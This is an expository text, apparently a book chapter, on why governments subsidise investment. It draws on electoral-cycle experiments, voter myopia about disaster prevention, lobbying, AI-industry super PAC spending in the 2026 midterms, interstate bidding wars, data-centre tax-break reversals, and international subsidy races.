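If voters reward officials for offering incentives, officials should be most eager to offer them just before an election. Jensen, Findley and Nielson (2016), in *Electoral Institutions and Electoral Cycles in Foreign Direct Investment*, tested this on officials who did not know they were part of an experiment. The researchers registered a consulting company, Globeus, and found a real manufacturer of electrical equipment that was thinking of expanding. In August 2013 Globeus emailed 3,117 American municipalities on the manufacturer's behalf and asked what incentives they might offer for a $2 million plant employing 25 people.

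The emails told some municipalities that the firm's announcement would come two months before their next election, and others that it would come one month after. The date made no detectable difference. Of the municipalities given the earlier date, 10.1 per cent offered an incentive, against 9.7 per cent of those given the later one. The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect, since the plausible range ran from 2.0 percentage points fewer offers before an election to 2.7 points more. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, so they could not quietly change it to fit the results.

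Jensen, Findley and Nielson did find an effect in a group they had not planned to examine. Among about 170 municipalities that had described manufacturing as the focus of their economic policy, 21 offered an incentive when the announcement would come before the election and 11 when it would come after. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with a large difference, and the three decline to draw a strong conclusion from this one.

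The result is only limited evidence against the pandering argument, because the experiment could detect only pandering that rises and falls with the electoral calendar. The researchers suspect that most municipalities make a standard offer to every firm that asks, and a mayor who pandered all the time would produce the same result. The experiment's plant, with 25 jobs, was also a much smaller prize than the survey's, with 1,000. But the experiment has the advantage of measuring what officials did, whereas the survey asked people to imagine their own reactions.

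Evidence is mixed on whether elected officials are more generous in general. Washington Monthly's *How Cities Compete for Business* (2013) quotes an analysis of more than 2,000 incentive deals, which found that elected mayors offered 14 per cent more money than managers appointed by a city council, and were less likely to have a programme to oversee the deals. In the field experiment, places with elected leaders were also more likely to make an offer in the simplest comparison, but the difference vanished, and in some versions reversed, once the researchers allowed for region and the time of year when elections fell. Places that leaned Republican were more likely to respond, although the party's free-market wing opposes "corporate welfare".

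### Which projects voters like

In *Beyond Pandering*, Jud (2023) tested whether voters welcome every project. In January 2022, he presented 1,999 Americans with a scenario in which their municipality competed with others for a foreign investment. In one version, an innovative German drug company would build a factory that created many well-paid jobs for local people, and local small businesses supported it. In the other, the project was a warehouse with 40 jobs, owned by a Chinese logistics company with a history of bribing officials, and local small businesses opposed it. Respondents rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, their council's decision on incentives.

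The factory's average rating was 6.39 and the warehouse's was 4.36. Outbidding other places raised the factory's rating from 6.19 to 6.61 but barely changed the warehouse's (4.38 to 4.34). A bigger tax break helped politicians only with a project that voters already liked, and even then it mattered much less than the choice of project. Respondents did not punish the council for paying more for the warehouse, possibly because they already disliked the decision so much.

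The two descriptions differed in many ways, so Jud also ran an experiment that varied each feature separately. The company's reputation and a promise to hire only local people had the largest effects on support for a tax break. Creating 500 jobs instead of 200 had a smaller effect, and higher wages made little difference. Jud measured approval of one decision instead of voting intentions, so the effects would probably be smaller in an election.

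These studies are consistent with a limited form of the pandering argument, in which leaders can gain from visibly trying to attract a project that voters already want, especially by avoiding blame if it goes elsewhere. The studies give little support to the stronger claim that elections make officials subsidise any firm that asks.

Respondents in the experiments were never told that a project might cause an accident. People may judge a project to be bad if they can picture its dangers in advance. In 2021 Grand Forks, North Dakota, offered a Chinese company a 90 per cent discount on local property taxes for a $700 million corn mill. Residents worried about wastewater, unfair competition for local farmers and possible spying, and in February 2023 the council stopped the project. Many risky technologies do not prompt such objections, because the danger is distant or only specialists understand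 it.

### Why prevention wins few votes

Natural disasters can be used to study how voters treat future harm, because governments spend money both before and after them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 American counties with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each. Relief went mostly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness spending covered things like flood protection, firefighters' training and earthquake planning. The study follows each county over time so that lasting political loyalties do not distort the results, and it also allows for national swings.

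Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief spending raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. They conclude that voters give presidents a strong incentive to fund relief but almost none to fund preparedness.

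The study suggests several reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than prevention. Relief goes to particular people as cheques, while a flood wall gives everyone a little protection. Television covers rescues more than drainage works, and the benefits of a precaution may arrive after the president who funded it has left office. Voters also cannot see what would have happened without the precaution.

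Elections can reward leaders for dropping safety rules that are worth their cost, particularly when a technology is risky. Suppose that a rule costs $1 million a year and removes a 2 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would cost $100 million. The rule prevents an average of $2 million a year in damage, twice its cost. But the chance of an accident without the rule is only about 8 per cent over a four-year term. A leader who drops the rule therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of facing the next election with the savings and no accident, while a leader who keeps it can show voters only its cost.

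Voters punish leaders for disasters, which gives leaders some reason to be careful. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French mayors were less likely to win re-election after a natural disaster. They also found that prevention plans reduced the damage to municipal budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for them. If a subsidised technology takes ten years to cause an accident, voters would probably punish a successor rather than the leader who approved the subsidy and got credit for it.

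More recent research suggests that voters do care about prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes work by Short and co-authors, who found support for prevention in surveys and in referendums on disaster policy. It also describes a 2023 survey in which voters were asked to divide $100 million between relief and preparedness. The typical respondent gave preparedness 48 per cent, far more than its share of actual spending. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor reached a similar conclusion in 2022, and that legislators typically think the public prefers relief.

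These findings can be reconciled with those of Healy and Malhotra. Surveys and referendums ask people about prevention directly, so they do not have to notice it for themselves. In a presidential election, voters judge four years of government at once and can easily overlook a flood wall that worked. Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed in 2019 that even sensible voters might reward relief over prevention if they were unsure whether the prevention was effective. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in which lack of information, rather than inexperience with disasters, explained opposition to preparedness.

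If voters care about future harm but cannot see what a precaution achieves, published accident records, independent inspections or a direct vote on the rule could raise the weight (d) that a leader gives to later harm. More information would not help if voters did not care about that harm.

### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Politicians also hear from organised groups, and some groups organise much more easily than others. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard explanation. Suppose 150 million taxpayers fund a $300 million subsidy, split equally among three firms. Each firm gains $100 million, so it is worth hiring lobbyists to defend the subsidy. Each taxpayer loses $2, which is too little to justify writing a letter. A taxpayer who did campaign against the subsidy would also do all the work but share the savings with everyone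 else, so most people leave the campaigning to others.

Economists describe subsidies for risky technologies as having concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. The possible harm from the technology is even more diffuse than the cost of the subsidy, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A few people living next to a proposed plant may organise against it, but the millions who might suffer from a rare, widespread accident have little reason to.

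George Stigler extended the argument to regulation in 1971. He proposed that industries seek government help and offer politicians votes and money in return. The help may be a cash subsidy, but many industries prefer rules that keep out new competitors. A company may therefore campaign for stricter safety rules out of self-interest if its rivals would find them harder to meet, though the rules may still benefit the public.

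This theory predicts that industry will win more often than it does. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, pointed out in 1980 that American legislators had passed many safety and environmental laws against the wishes of well-organised industries. He credited activists and ambitious politicians who made the public aware of a harm, often after a scandal or disaster. Widely shared interests can therefore prevail over an industry's, but usually only after someone has publicised the danger.

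### Rivalry, lobbying and votes in federal subsidies

Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy*, compared several possible influences on federal subsidies to large American firms from 2010 to 2021. They matched a subsidy database with company records to get about 2.5 million observations, each covering one firm in one year. The firm received a federal subsidy in only 0.35 per cent of these. They estimated how a firm's chance of receiving a subsidy varied with its industry, location and lobbying.

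| Characteristic of the firm | Effect on its yearly chance of a subsidy |
|---|---|
| Industry that China's "Made in China 2025" plan targets | +0.17 percentage points |
| More local competition from Chinese imports (one standard deviation) | +0.025 points |
| Lobbying ties to Democrats | +0.21 points |
| Lobbying ties to Republicans | +0.28 points |
| Location in a swing district or one loyal to the president | No clear effect |
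| Military industry | No clear effect |

A firm's odds of receiving a subsidy were about 65 per cent higher if the Chinese plan targeted its industry, and slightly more than twice as high if it had Republican ties. These effects look small in absolute terms only because subsidies are rare. Rivalry with China and political connections both seem to matter, but the government did not clearly favour firms in places where the president needed votes or already had them.

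The lobbying result does not prove that connections win subsidies. Lin and Zhu count a firm as connected to a party if it had lobbied on a bill that one of the party's legislators sponsored. Firms with large projects that qualify for support have more reason to lobby, so some might have received the money anyway. Lin and Zhu also record only whether a firm received support, so a small grant counts the same as a huge loan.

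The lack of an effect for military industry is easier to explain, because the Pentagon supports its suppliers mainly through contracts, which are not in the data. Despite the result for swing districts, elections may influence how much a government spends on an industry without deciding which district gets the money. Competition with China is also popular in its own right. Lin and Zhu cite a 2021 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in which 79 per cent of Americans supported government funding of emerging technologies to gain an edge over foreign competitors. A president who subsidises a technology to stay ahead of a rival can therefore also expect to please voters across the country.

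### AI companies' money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors became major election donors in 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate the spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single, light set of national rules in place of state laws. Public First, set up by two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, wants stricter regulation.

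Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, part of a rival network, raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the whole election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

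The table shows how the two networks used the money, with figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future had the better record partly because it chose easier races. Many of its candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI. It often lost competitive races in the general election. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Other outlets put the figure at $4.8 million, since several linked committees paid for the campaign. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent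 more than $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina who also lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

The most expensive fight between the two networks was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored a bill to regulate AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. The bill would have required them to publish their security plans, report serious incidents, and ensure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Leading the Future said in an advertisement that the bill would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. The network spent $8 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June.

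Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what the industry spent, so it is not clear that industry money decided the result. It is hard to say what effect the spending had without knowing how voters would have chosen if neither network had spent anything. The November results are also hard to interpret, because a national swing to the Democrats defeated several Republicans whom Leading the Future supported and several whom Public First supported.

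Spending on this scale may influence legislators without changing election results. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to frighten politicians out of supporting AI safety rules. If the threat worked, some bills would never be introduced, and a count of election wins and losses would not show this. The pattern of spending is consistent with this aim. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Few people vote in primaries, so an attack there can do more damage to a sitting politician. But a committee that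 wants influence with the next Congress would also back likely winners early to earn their goodwill.

The industry's advertisements often avoided mentioning AI. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, never mentioned it. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that the advertisement instead praised Gober for promoting American technology investment in the race to beat China. The industry evidently thought that voters would respond better to investment and competition with China than to AI itself.

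### How much AI mattered to voters

Most Americans say they want AI regulation. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed the technology down. Gold reports that two months later the Pew Research Center found almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. At the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

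It is uncertain how many people voted on the issue of AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. HR NEWS, writing just before the election, reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. Someone asked about a single issue can call it a major factor without weighing it against others, whereas a ranking requires them to compare AI with issues such as prices or health care. The 56 per cent also includes people who were thinking about electricity bills, which had already turned many voters against tax breaks for data centres. The rankings are therefore a better guide to how many votes AI safety could change.

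Gallup told respondents that rules might slow AI development, but not that a rival might then overtake the United States. The Chicago Council's question mentioned an edge over foreign competitors but not accidents. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 59 per cent would have agreed with both statements. A leader can appeal to all of them by funding the technology now and promising to make it safe. Voters can check before the next election whether the money arrived, but they may not learn for years whether the safety rules were good enough.

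The midterms may still change how politicians behave, because politicians act on what they believe voters want. Democrats in several states campaigned against data centres and won. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Bores said afterwards that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign". Bores's side benefits if people accept this explanation, and the Democrats might have won many of the same seats without mentioning AI. But candidates who believe Bores have a reason to refuse the industry's money and vote for stricter rules, much as candidates in 1960 had a reason to warn of a missile gap whether or not it existed.

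## How states and countries bid for investment with subsidies

Governors offer tax breaks partly because voters like new factories and partly because other governors offer tax breaks too. A factory or data centre that could go to any of several places is mobile investment, and those places can bid for it. A state that refuses to bid may lose the project to a neighbour. The states may therefore end up subsidising a plant that one of them would have got anyway.

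### Two states and one plant

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm will build a plant in one of two states that suit it equally well. The plant would be worth 60 in wages and taxes to the residents of the state that gets it. Each governor counts a further 30 in political value, such as the votes a visible new plant may win. Both governors also count the full cost of a subsidy, so each gains by winning the plant with any subsidy below 90. If one offers 50, the other offers 55, and the bids rise until they reach 90.

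The winning state's residents pay 90 for a plant worth 60 to them, so they lose 30. The firm would have built the plant in one of the two states anyway, and without subsidies that state's residents would have gained the full 60. Bidding has therefore cost the residents of the two states 90 in total, all of which goes to the firm, without creating any extra jobs.

Bidding also leaves the governors worse off. If neither offered a subsidy, each would have an even chance of winning a plant that the governor values at 90, for an expected gain of 45. After a bidding war, neither has any net gain. But a governor who offers 1 against a rival who offers nothing is certain to win the plant and gains 89, so an informal promise not to bid is hard to keep. This is very close to a prisoner's dilemma.

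Politics is only part of the problem. Even if the governors cared only about their residents, the bids would rise to 60. The residents would then only break even, because the subsidy would give the firm everything they gained from the plant.

Harm that reaches both states does not lower the bids. If the plant would cause 40 of expected harm in each state wherever it was built, the total harm of 80 would exceed the benefit of 60. The bids would still rise to 90, because a governor who dropped out would suffer the same harm and lose the plant.

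### What American states get for their money

*Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) examined 543 large deals between American states or cities and individual firms from 2002 to 2017. The average deal gave a firm $178 million for about 1,500 promised jobs, or roughly $120,000 a job. A tenth of the deals cost $1 million a job or more. Most of the money went to big, profitable companies.

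When Volkswagen looked for an American factory site in 2008, it considered 400 metropolitan areas, cut the list to 12, and then chose between Chattanooga, Tennessee, and Huntsville, Alabama, which are less than two hours apart by car. Alabama offered at least $386 million. Tennessee won with a package of $558 million in land, roads, training and tax relief, in exchange for 2,000 jobs and an investment of almost $1 billion. State officials predicted that the factory would lead to 14,000 jobs in all. In the county around Chattanooga, the number of jobs making vehicles and other transport equipment rose from about 750 to nearly 3,500, but Slattery and Zidar could not detect a rise in total employment.

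Struggling places may offer larger subsidies, which would distort a simple comparison of places with and without them. Slattery and Zidar therefore compared each county that won a firm with the runner-up, assuming the two would otherwise have developed in similar ways. After the deal, the winning counties had about 1,500 more jobs in the firm's own industry than the runners-up, about as many as the average firm had promised. There was no clear gain in other industries, total employment or the share of people in work. House prices fell by about 4 per cent relative to the runners-up, although this relative decline may have begun before the deal.

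The study provides only weak evidence of wider growth, but it doesn't rule it out. The counties in the comparison had 280,000 jobs on average, and the estimated effect on total employment was a loss of about 1,900 jobs, with a margin of error of more than 10,000 in either direction. If a typical new plant had created another 1,500 jobs in local shops and suppliers, they would not have been detectable. The results do count against gains as large as Tennessee's officials predicted, because an average gain of 14,000 jobs is well outside that range. The comparison also assumes that the runner-up was a serious candidate. A firm that wants a bigger subsidy has a reason to name an unlikely one, in which case the true effects would be smaller than estimated.

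Slattery and Zidar also found signs that subsidies have political value. When a governor was up for re-election, the state increased its incentive spending per person by more than 20 per cent in half of cases, compared with a fifth of cases otherwise. The field experiment with a real manufacturer found no such election effect among municipalities. One possible reason for the difference is that governors control larger budgets and can announce larger plants.

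### When a bid is worth making

Subsidies can help if they move a plant to where it does the most good. Suppose one of the two states is poor, and the plant is worth 100 to its residents because many of them are out of work, but only 60 to residents of the richer state. The poor state's governor will now bid up to 130 and the other only 90, so the poor state wins at just over 90 and its residents gain almost 10. Without subsidies, the firm might just as easily have chosen the richer state. Bidding has put the plant where it is worth 40 more to residents, although the firm has taken most of the benefit.

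American deals partly fit this argument. Counties with average wages below $40,000 paid more than $350,000 a job, while those with average wages above $100,000 paid less than $100,000. But this may be because firms demand more money to go to a poor county. The poorest places also rarely win. Income per person in the winning counties was about $7,000 higher than in the average county. If the poor state in the example could afford to offer only 50, the richer state would take the plant at that price. Slattery and Zidar suggest that directing money to the most distressed regions may require a larger federal role.

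A new plant may also help firms that receive no subsidy, for instance by training workers they later hire or by attracting suppliers. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti found in 2010 that existing factories became substantially more productive after a large plant opened nearby. Slattery and Zidar applied their own method to the plants from those earlier studies and also found wider gains. They think their own sample gave different results because they selected deals by the size of the subsidy rather than the size of the investment. A state can't count on a large subsidy to bring the wider benefits that a large investment may bring.

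All these arguments depend on the subsidy changing the firm's decision. Timothy Bartik, an economist who has studied incentives for decades, argues that most recipients would have made the same choice without the money. Slattery's research suggests that subsidies do influence where the largest plants go.

States have sometimes agreed to stop bidding against each other. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri promised not to pay firms to move across the state line that divides Kansas City. Both rushed to complete large deals just before the agreement took effect. The European Union goes further by restricting the subsidies its member countries may give.

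### The tax break that outgrew its forecasts

Data centres have tested the idea that a state must keep bidding for investment. Thirty-eight American states had some form of sales-tax break for them in 2026, according to CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*. Most adopted the break when data centres were much smaller and mainly served websites and video streaming.

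Servers make up a large part of the cost of a data centre, and operators replace them every few years. If an operator buys $1 billion of servers every four years in a state with a 6 per cent sales tax, a sales tax exemption saves it $300 million over 20 years. Tennessee officials could put a price on their package for Volkswagen when they signed the deal, but the cost of an exemption depends on how much companies later decide to spend. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they spent far more than expected.

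Ohio's tax department forecast in late 2024 that the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres would cost $136 million in the 2025 fiscal year. It actually cost almost $1.57 billion in 2025, nearly 12 times as much, and local governments lost another $446 million, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. When the accounting firm EY compared 15 states, Ohio had the lowest effective tax rate on data centres, at 1.2 per cent, while California's was 16.9 per cent, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished.

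In 2025 Ohio's legislature voted to end the state's tax exemption for data centres, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change because the centres brought jobs and construction work. In May 2026, after journalists reported the exemption's true cost, DeWine paused new applications while legislators studied the industry. Companies that already had the exemption kept it, in some cases under contracts lasting decades. In August, according to Donaldson's *DeWine* (2026), he left the decision on the exemption to the next governor.

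Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, has exempted their equipment from sales tax since 2010. JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*, reports that the exemption cost $2.7 billion from fiscal year 2015 to 2024, more than half of what the state spent on business incentives. About $1 billion of that was in 2024, and by 2026 the annual cost had reached about $1.6 billion. Five companies received 82 per cent of the benefit in 2023, according to the Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group.

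Democrats in Virginia's Senate tried to end the exemption starting in 2027. The House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, wanted to keep the state's existing agreements with companies, according to WTOP (2026). The dispute held up the budget for months. In June the two sides agreed to keep the exemption and to tax data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million.

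New Jersey limited its AI subsidy programme to $500 million. When Governor Phil Murphy signed it into law in 2024, he said the state would become "a frontrunner in generative AI innovation" (NJEDA, *Governor Murphy Signs Legislation to Spur Investment in New Jersey's AI Sector*, 2024). Only one company, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, won an award before the state stopped the programme. It received the maximum award, $250 million, towards a $1.8 billion data centre that will create 143 jobs, according to 世界新聞網's *AI數據中心引居民反彈 新州終止獎勵計畫*. That is about $1.7 million a job, more than ten times the average in Slattery and Zidar's sample.

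Both houses passed the 2026 repeal within about a month of its introduction, and the Assembly vote was 74 to 4 (Seewald, 2026, *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits*). Governor Mikie Sherrill, Murphy's successor, signed it on 27 August 2026, but CoreWeave keeps its award.

By September, governors or legislators in more than ten states, including Illinois, had stopped or cut back their tax breaks. Other states kept theirs, and industry advisers expected Indiana, West Virginia and Wyoming to attract some of the projects lost elsewhere. Georgia's exemption could cost $2.5 billion in state and local revenue in 2026, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (Robinson, 2026).

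Washington state moved more slowly from offering subsidies to withdrawing them. It gave data centres in rural counties a tax break in 2010 and extended it to the Seattle area in 2022. Legislators later ended the part covering replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. In December 2026 Governor Bob Ferguson proposed ending the rest for new data centres, worth about $25 million a year. His plan, which needs the legislature's approval, would also make operators pay for the power they use and publish their water and energy consumption. Drew MacEwen, a Republican state senator, called it a sign "that says business is not welcome here". A coalition of more than 100 organisations said it fell far short and asked for a moratorium on building.

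### Whether data centres would have come anyway

The data centre industry defends its tax exemptions mainly by pointing to investment. Amazon has spent nearly $40 billion on data centres in Ohio since 2015, and companies with exemptions there reported investing $27.2 billion in 2025. In Virginia, data centres made up 84 per cent of the capital investment that the state's development agency tracked between the 2022 and 2024 fiscal years, according to the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. But these totals include any projects the companies would have built without a tax break, so they don't measure how much investment the exemptions added.

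JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's auditors, estimates that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's economy, mostly through construction. About 1,500 people work on a typical building at the busiest stage of construction, and about 50 work there full time once it opens. Local governments can gain much more than the state. In the five places with well-established data centres, the industry provided from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue. A county that collects property tax can therefore have good reason to welcome a data centre even while the state loses money on it.

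Exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax can also be defended as normal tax policy. States often exempt the machines that manufacturers buy, because otherwise customers would pay tax on both the product and the equipment used to make it. Data centres have some claim to the same treatment. But that argument would justify exempting business equipment in general, and it does not depend on the promises of jobs and investment that many states attached to their data-centre exemptions.

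Companies unanimously told Virginia's auditors that losing the tax exemption would make the state less attractive, though they would have reason to say so even if it were untrue. In Ohio, state senator Bill Blessing said the companies are "not going to move away", while Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition argued that their purchases depended on the tax break. Attack of the Fanboy's *Ohio's Republican Governor suspends tax exemption for data centers*, which summarises a report by The Hill, quotes both. Virginia also has fast fibre-optic networks, available land and large customers nearby, which a tax break elsewhere cannot easily replace. When 38 states offer similar exemptions, no state gains much of an advantage from its own, but the first to withdraw might still lose projects.

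The reversals of 2026 are therefore surprising, since the bidding example suggests that no governor should want to withdraw alone. One explanation is that attracting a data centre went from gaining governors political support to losing it. Suppose a plant is worth 60 to residents. If a governor expects attracting it to lose political support worth 30, the governor will bid at most 30. If the expected loss is 70, the governor will want the firm to pay at least 10 to come. Virginia's electricity tax and Washington's proposed conditions look like prices of this kind. New Jersey has gone ahead with a law that requires data centres to bring their own clean energy, although WHYY reported a warning that this would drive them to Pennsylvania.

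The shortage of suitable sites may also have helped the states. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and needed large amounts of land and power quickly, so a state with both could ask for more. Ian Boccaccio, a tax adviser to data-centre companies, called the opposition "a passing fad" and predicted it would end in two years. If demand for sites fell, governors might start bidding again.

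### The harms that changed politicians' minds

Lost revenue was the main reason Ohio changed its policy. Voters had shown little interest in the exemption until journalists reported its cost. One legislator complained that the legislature had learned the figure from the newspaper. The reporting raised c in the leader's total because voters noticed a cost they had overlooked.

Electricity bills mattered most in New Jersey and shaped the compromise in Virginia. Balvir Singh, who sponsored New Jersey's repeal in the Assembly, cited rising bills and said that companies with such wealthy backers did not need the money. Spanberger said Virginia's new tax would make sure the industry "does not drive up costs for Virginia families", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). Virginia's auditors found in 2024 that data centres were paying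 the full cost of their own service, but estimated that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the state would need many new power stations and lines.

Water was a secondary concern at state level. New Jersey now requires operators to report their water and energy use every six months (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law*), and Ferguson's plan would set water standards. Most data centres in Virginia use no more water than a large office building, although a few use far more. Noise mattered mainly to local governments. A third of Virginia's data centres are near homes, and some neighbours complain of a constant low hum, though it rarely breaks the noise rules. More than three dozen New Jersey towns have voted to block new data centres, largely under pressure from residents.

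None of these politicians gave the dangers of AI itself as a reason for ending a tax break. The New Jersey governor's office cited energy costs, water, transparency and union jobs to justify Sherrill's policies, and said that communities could still benefit from AI innovation. DeWine still described data centres as essential to the economy. A possible exception is the Ohio committee's plan to study the "security impact" of data centres, but that phrase may not refer to what AI systems might do. Even the president of Washington AI Resistance, which wants a pause in construction, spoke of the costs to communities.

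Politicians' stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since politicians choose arguments they expect to persuade. Many voters distrust AI, which may have made them readier to believe that data centres were raising their bills. But none of the reversals required fear of AI accidents, and removing the tax breaks does not reduce the danger of accidents, because a company that builds in Wyoming instead of Ohio can run the same AI system there. A state can hold down electricity prices by refusing a data centre, at least if its neighbours do not share its power supply, but refusing does not protect its residents from a dangerous AI.

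### When one country's subsidy follows another's

Countries also compete for factories, and fear of a rival gives them another reason to bid. Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, studies China, the European Union and the United States using the New Industrial Policy Observatory, a database set up by the International Monetary Fund and the monitoring group Global Trade Alert. The database records measures that favour some firms over others, such as subsidies, tariffs and export bans. The yearly number of such measures rose from about 1,100 before 2020 to nearly 1,900 in 2022–2024. Among US measures with a stated reason, the share justified by national security or geopolitics was more than a third in 2020–2022 and then rose further.

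Martín Espejo measured how often one of the three economies subsidised a product within 12 months of another doing so. Between 2009 and 2016, about one-third to two-thirds of subsidies followed a rival's in this way. After 2020 the share often exceeded 60 to 80 per cent, especially when China or the United States had subsidised first.

Many of these subsidies would have come close together by chance, so their timing alone does not show that governments were copying each other. Suppose the United States subsidises a certain product at random times, with a 40 per cent chance of doing so in any 12-month period. Then 40 per cent of China's subsidies for that product will follow an American one within a year, even if Chinese officials ignore the United States. If American subsidies become 70 per cent more frequent, roughly as the number of all recorded measures did, the figure rises to about 58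 per cent. Some of the increase after 2020 would therefore have happened without any change in how governments responded to each other.

Governments may also be reacting to the same event rather than to each other. The pandemic gave all three economies a reason to support medical supplies and computer chips, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did for energy. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026), an IMF assessment from May, counts at least 305 measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in its first two months. Many of those measures must have followed another country's within a year, but the war was the common cause. Better evidence of copying would be a subsidy that followed a rival's sooner than chance predicts, for a product that no shared crisis had affected, and that officials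 justified in documents by citing the rival's subsidy.

A government can also respond to a rival's subsidy by restricting imports. A matching subsidy helps its own producers compete, as Tennessee's offer did against Alabama's, but it increases total spending on subsidies. A tariff keeps the rival's subsidised goods out, which reduces what the rival gains from its subsidy and might discourage governments from offering one in the first place. The following table, from Martín Espejo (2025), *The Architecture of Defensive Responses*, shows how often a tariff on the same product followed a subsidy within two years, for subsidies awarded from 2017 to 2025.

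| Subsidy from | Followed by a US tariff | Followed by an EU tariff | Followed by a Chinese tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 30% | – |
| European Union | 31% | – | 16% |
| United States | – | 32% | 42% |

Martín Espejo calls these responses retaliation, but the figures are based only on matching products and timing. In 2018 and 2019 the United States put tariffs on most of its imports from China, for reasons that included the theft of American technology. A Chinese subsidy from 2017 would count as having provoked one of these tariffs if the product was the same. Coincidence also becomes more likely over longer periods. Within six months, 21 per cent of Chinese subsidies were followed by an American tariff on the same product, and within two years 44 per cent were.

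Trade-defence cases are better evidence of retaliation, because some require officials to investigate whether a foreign subsidy has harmed domestic producers. The European Union opened such cases within a year on products covered by 17 per cent of Chinese subsidies. This figure includes cases about unfairly low prices, which need not involve a subsidy. Most subsidies seem to provoke no immediate response of this kind, which Martín Espejo takes as a sign that governments do not regard every foreign subsidy as a threat.

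What governments should do depends on why subsidies spread. If each government fears losing an industry to the others, an agreement to hold back could save all of them money, as a truce between two states could. If governments are responding to a shared crisis, such an agreement would do less and might stop them from dealing with a real shortage. Jakubik and colleagues accept that when one country subsidises a strategic industry, others often follow, and they warn of a costly race that could leave everyone worse off. They add that avoiding this race requires cooperation, which political tensions are making harder.

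The benefits of winning may also be smaller than governments expect. Jakubik and colleagues find that subsidies tend to make industries more competitive only briefly, and mostly when those industries were already competitive. Subsidised firms invest more for years, but their gains in output and productivity fade quickly and can reverse. Support for clean energy has had stronger and more lasting effects. General reforms, such as better regulation, can raise output in inefficient industries by as much as 10 per cent over the medium term, five times the gain from industrial policy.

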